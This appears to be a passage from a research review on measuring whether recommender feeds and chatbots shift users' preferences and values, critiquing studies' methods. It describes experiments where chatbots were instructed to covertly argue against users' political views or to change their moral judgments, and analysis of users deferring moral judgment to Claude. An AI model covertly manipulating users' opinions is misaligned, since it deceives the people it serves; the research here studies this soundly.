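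A historical theory seems to need a standard for how preferences form, but not a baseline trajectory for the preferences. Predicting what would happen if the system were different does require a baseline trajectory. If Peter's friend would have worn him down with the same repetitive articles, banning the political feed would not make his interest in politics any more his own. A regulator considering a ban therefore needs to know what the friend would have done, but Peter can ask whether his interest is really his without knowing this.

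## Detecting preference shifts in real users

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues raised or lowered some of a system's predictions of how much people would like an item before showing them the predictions. People's own ratings moved towards the number they had seen, an effect known as anchoring. But someone who has just read "4.5 stars" may give a higher rating without having enjoyed the item any more. Later studies follow people's opinions and values for days or weeks, but researchers still have to infer preferences from answers and behaviour.

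### How much answers vary on their own

People's answers also change when no system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, laypeople decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Over up to two weeks, 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

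These figures imply a lot of apparent change. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 10% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. At 20%, they will differ in 32%. A platform that surveyed its users before and after introducing a new recommender could find that almost a third gave a different answer the second time, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

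Asking the same question twice in one session helps show how much a person's answers vary when their preferences haven't changed, because few people revise their values within minutes. If their answers differ no more between sessions than within them, there is little reason to think their preferences have shifted. The kidney study did find some drift. Statistical models fitted to one person's choices in different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. About half of the participants, those with the steadier answers, also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

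A randomised control group solves part of this problem, because ordinary instability affects both groups equally. Any difference between their averages beyond what chance would produce is therefore due to the system. But as with Pearl's medical trials, we can't tell from the averages which people the system changed.

### Changing what people see

Randomly assigning feeds to real users carries out the intervention do(Feed). This tests whether the feed affects preferences through any path, but it does not show whether the recommender had an incentive to change them.

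*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment on X, run without the company's help. A browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party. After three days with their ordinary feeds, some participants saw far fewer of these posts for a week and others saw somewhat more.

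Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to at least three years of change in American polarisation, but the estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while participants scrolled, but not in the survey afterwards. The change in warmth was therefore probably more than a passing mood, but a survey on the day after the experiment can't show that it lasted.

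The control groups kept the feed that X had chosen for them, so the comparison is with the existing recommender. It measures the effect of moving hostile posts up or down the feed, but not how people would feel if X had never had an algorithm.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study is two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. Each effect in the table is the difference between people who switched and people who kept their original feed. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

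| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events, combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No effect | No effect |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Share following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

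Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse this. The sample for switching off was three times larger, so a lack of data is an unlikely explanation. Gauthier and colleagues point instead to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Afterwards, even the chronological feeds of these users contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the control group. People who had used the algorithm for years already followed such accounts, and they kept them when they switched it off. As a causal path, this is

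Feed → Accounts followed → Later feed → Opinions.

Both experiments compare the algorithmic feed with the chronological one, but the chronological feed is a different baseline in each. If someone has long used the algorithmic feed, the algorithm has already influenced which accounts they follow, and so what their chronological feed contains. Switching the algorithm off therefore measures the effect of stopping, which can be zero even if the algorithm changed that person's opinions years ago. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one in 2020. It is also a good reason to model a different recommender from when the person joined the platform, as Carroll and colleagues try to do, instead of only from today.

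This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred the chronological one were older and better educated. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences didn't change the result, but it can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a wish for control. The researchers also never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same person, so they didn't observe anyone keeping new opinions without it. Even if someone did keep them, it might be because she still saw the same activists every day. In a Markov decision process, the lasting change might be in the state of the world, her list of accounts, as much as in her preferences.

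Only the first of the two studies of X found an effect on hostility between the parties, possibly because the studies tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues specifically moved the posts most likely to cause hostility, while X's algorithm changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see.

Dropout can also bias a comparison with a control group. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. It compared the change in each group with the change in a control group, and this comparison subtracts any drift the groups share. Of the 17,095 people who installed its browser extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. If one of the algorithms irritated some kinds of people so much that they left, those who remained would no longer resemble the control group, and part of the difference in results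 would reflect who had stayed.

### Talking to a chatbot

A chatbot might change more minds than a feed because it can argue with its user, but this seems to depend heavily on whether the subject comes up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed some people's assistants to argue covertly against their users' views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other assistants had no such instruction.

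Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One group that had used ordinary assistants then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 SD.

The platform's logs partly explain the gap. Although the researchers encouraged conversations about economics, basic income never came up in the conversations of 40% of the people with a persuasive assistant. If the instruction had no effect on them, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 SD. This is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark must also persuade much less than a discussion of the topic.

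The timing differed too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with assistants that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 SD at first, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.2 SD after three weeks, well above the covert effect.

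Some effects fade much faster. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where his partner does not want to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them reason without recommending anything. The control group instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations, so the comparison separates the effect of conversing from that of reading AI-written text, although conversing also took nearly four minutes longer.

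After the conversation, participants put more weight on personal goals such as achievement, relative to social ones, than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The differences had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values from the values active in a particular judgment, and apparently only the active values had shifted. A study that stopped after the conversation could easily have reported a preference shift.

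The same study shows how easily a questionnaire can create an apparent change in values. To avoid repeating questions, the researchers divided a standard questionnaire into three parts and used one part per dilemma. Some average scores differed by as much as 0.37 points between parts, about the size of the effect the researchers were looking for. They varied the order of the parts so that these differences would not be mistaken for real changes.

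By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) reports effects that were still present after two weeks. The 53 participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and others with one that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed.

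In this design, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Because answers are unstable, unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones, and unusually low ratings by higher ones, even without persuasion. The average for the control acts, about 5.5, would not reveal this, because the downward and upward shifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses rule out regression as the explanation. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a simpler safeguard. Velez and colleagues also argued against people's existing views, but they had a separate control group that started from similar positions, so regression affected both groups alike.

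*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials about a taste rather than an opinion. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

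| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The comparison group, which discussed non-personal topics, also used ChatGPT every day. The trial therefore tests what personal conversations add, not any effect that daily use had on everyone. The groups' initial preferences for AI also differed more than random assignment would usually produce, assuming the groups were of similar size. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, and uneven dropout may have made the groups differ in other ways. The researchers did not check whether the change lasted beyond the 28 days.

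People's beliefs may have changed more than their preferences. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues gave people five minutes to share an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and 70% would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The people in the AI group may have wanted the same things from a listener all along and learned that an AI could provide them.

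These control groups don't show whether a change was for the better. To assess that, *DeliberationBench* (2026) adds a second comparison. It tests whether people's attitudes to policies move in the same direction after a chat with an AI as attitudes did in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue at length with balanced information. A control group that chats about travel helps to establish what the AI caused. The polls stand in for the informed user, but this baseline can't show how people reached their conclusions.

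### Reading the conversations

Researchers can study how a chatbot changes someone by analyzing what it and the user wrote. *Who's in Charge?* does this for 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated several kinds of potential harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

One of these is "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate their moral judgments to the AI. In a severe case, a user systematically asks the AI what is right and says she trusts only its guidance. Moral learning doesn't count as distortion if the AI offers several perspectives and leaves the judgment to the user. The rating is therefore one of the few measures discussed here that depends on the process by which a value might change, not just the size of the change.

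Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In a sample of conversations with moderate or severe potential, users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict and seldom questioned it.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce most of that figure.

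The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened, and found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but detected no case for value judgments. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the method depends on signs within a single conversation, such as a user saying she regrets having listened. Beth, who was delighted with the values the brainwashers gave her, would have shown no such sign. Users' approval is no better a guide, since they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation.

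A larger problem is the lack of a comparison with advice from other sources. A user who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative, and accepts the answer, might have accepted the same answer from a friend or a magazine. The paper also finds that potential harm became more common during 2025 in conversations users submitted as feedback, but it acknowledges that the mix of people submitting them may have changed.

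### Recording both at once

The randomised studies and the conversation analysis therefore each provide evidence that the other lacks. In Ruth's graph, randomising her feed would let researchers estimate its total effect on people like her, but not separate the direct path from the one through reflection. Her conversations might show whether she weighed an argument or deferred to the AI, but not what she would have thought without the AI.

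A few of the experiments collected some evidence of how preferences shifted. Gauthier and colleagues recorded which accounts people followed. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's written advice with their own conversation and with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice more closely resembled the participant's own conversation, which is good evidence that the conversation influenced it. Participants' ratings of the AI were much less informative, since they did not reliably predict whose values had shifted.

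Shi and colleagues went furthest by classifying the messages people and ChatGPT exchanged during the 28 days. The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose an AI at the end, even after controlling for initial preference and assigned topic. But only the topic was randomly assigned, so people who were already warming to the AI may have confided in it more and received more validation as a result. To find out whether validation caused the shift, the researchers would have had to randomize it too.

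A study that fully combined the two kinds of evidence would record:

1. Ruth's answers to the same questions on several occasions before the study begins, including twice in one sitting, to measure her ordinary instability.
2. Which system she was randomly assigned to, with some people assigned to none, and everything it showed her, including what she ignored.
3. How she came to any new view: what she read, whether she looked at the other side, and what reasons she gives.
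4. Which ways of being influenced she accepts, asked before the study and again after she has seen an accurate account of what happened.
5. Her choices from a standard set of posts, the same for everyone, some weeks after the system has been switched off. This would help to separate a change in her tastes from a change in what she is shown.

Researchers could also prompt a random half of each group to stop and think about what they had read. If the feed changed opinions less among people who received the prompt, this would suggest that part of its usual effect depends on people not reflecting.

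The questions themselves might change people. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, so a participant who has to explain her new interest in politics every week may start to reconsider it. Researchers could put these questions to only some of the participants, again chosen at random, and compare their final answers with everyone else's.
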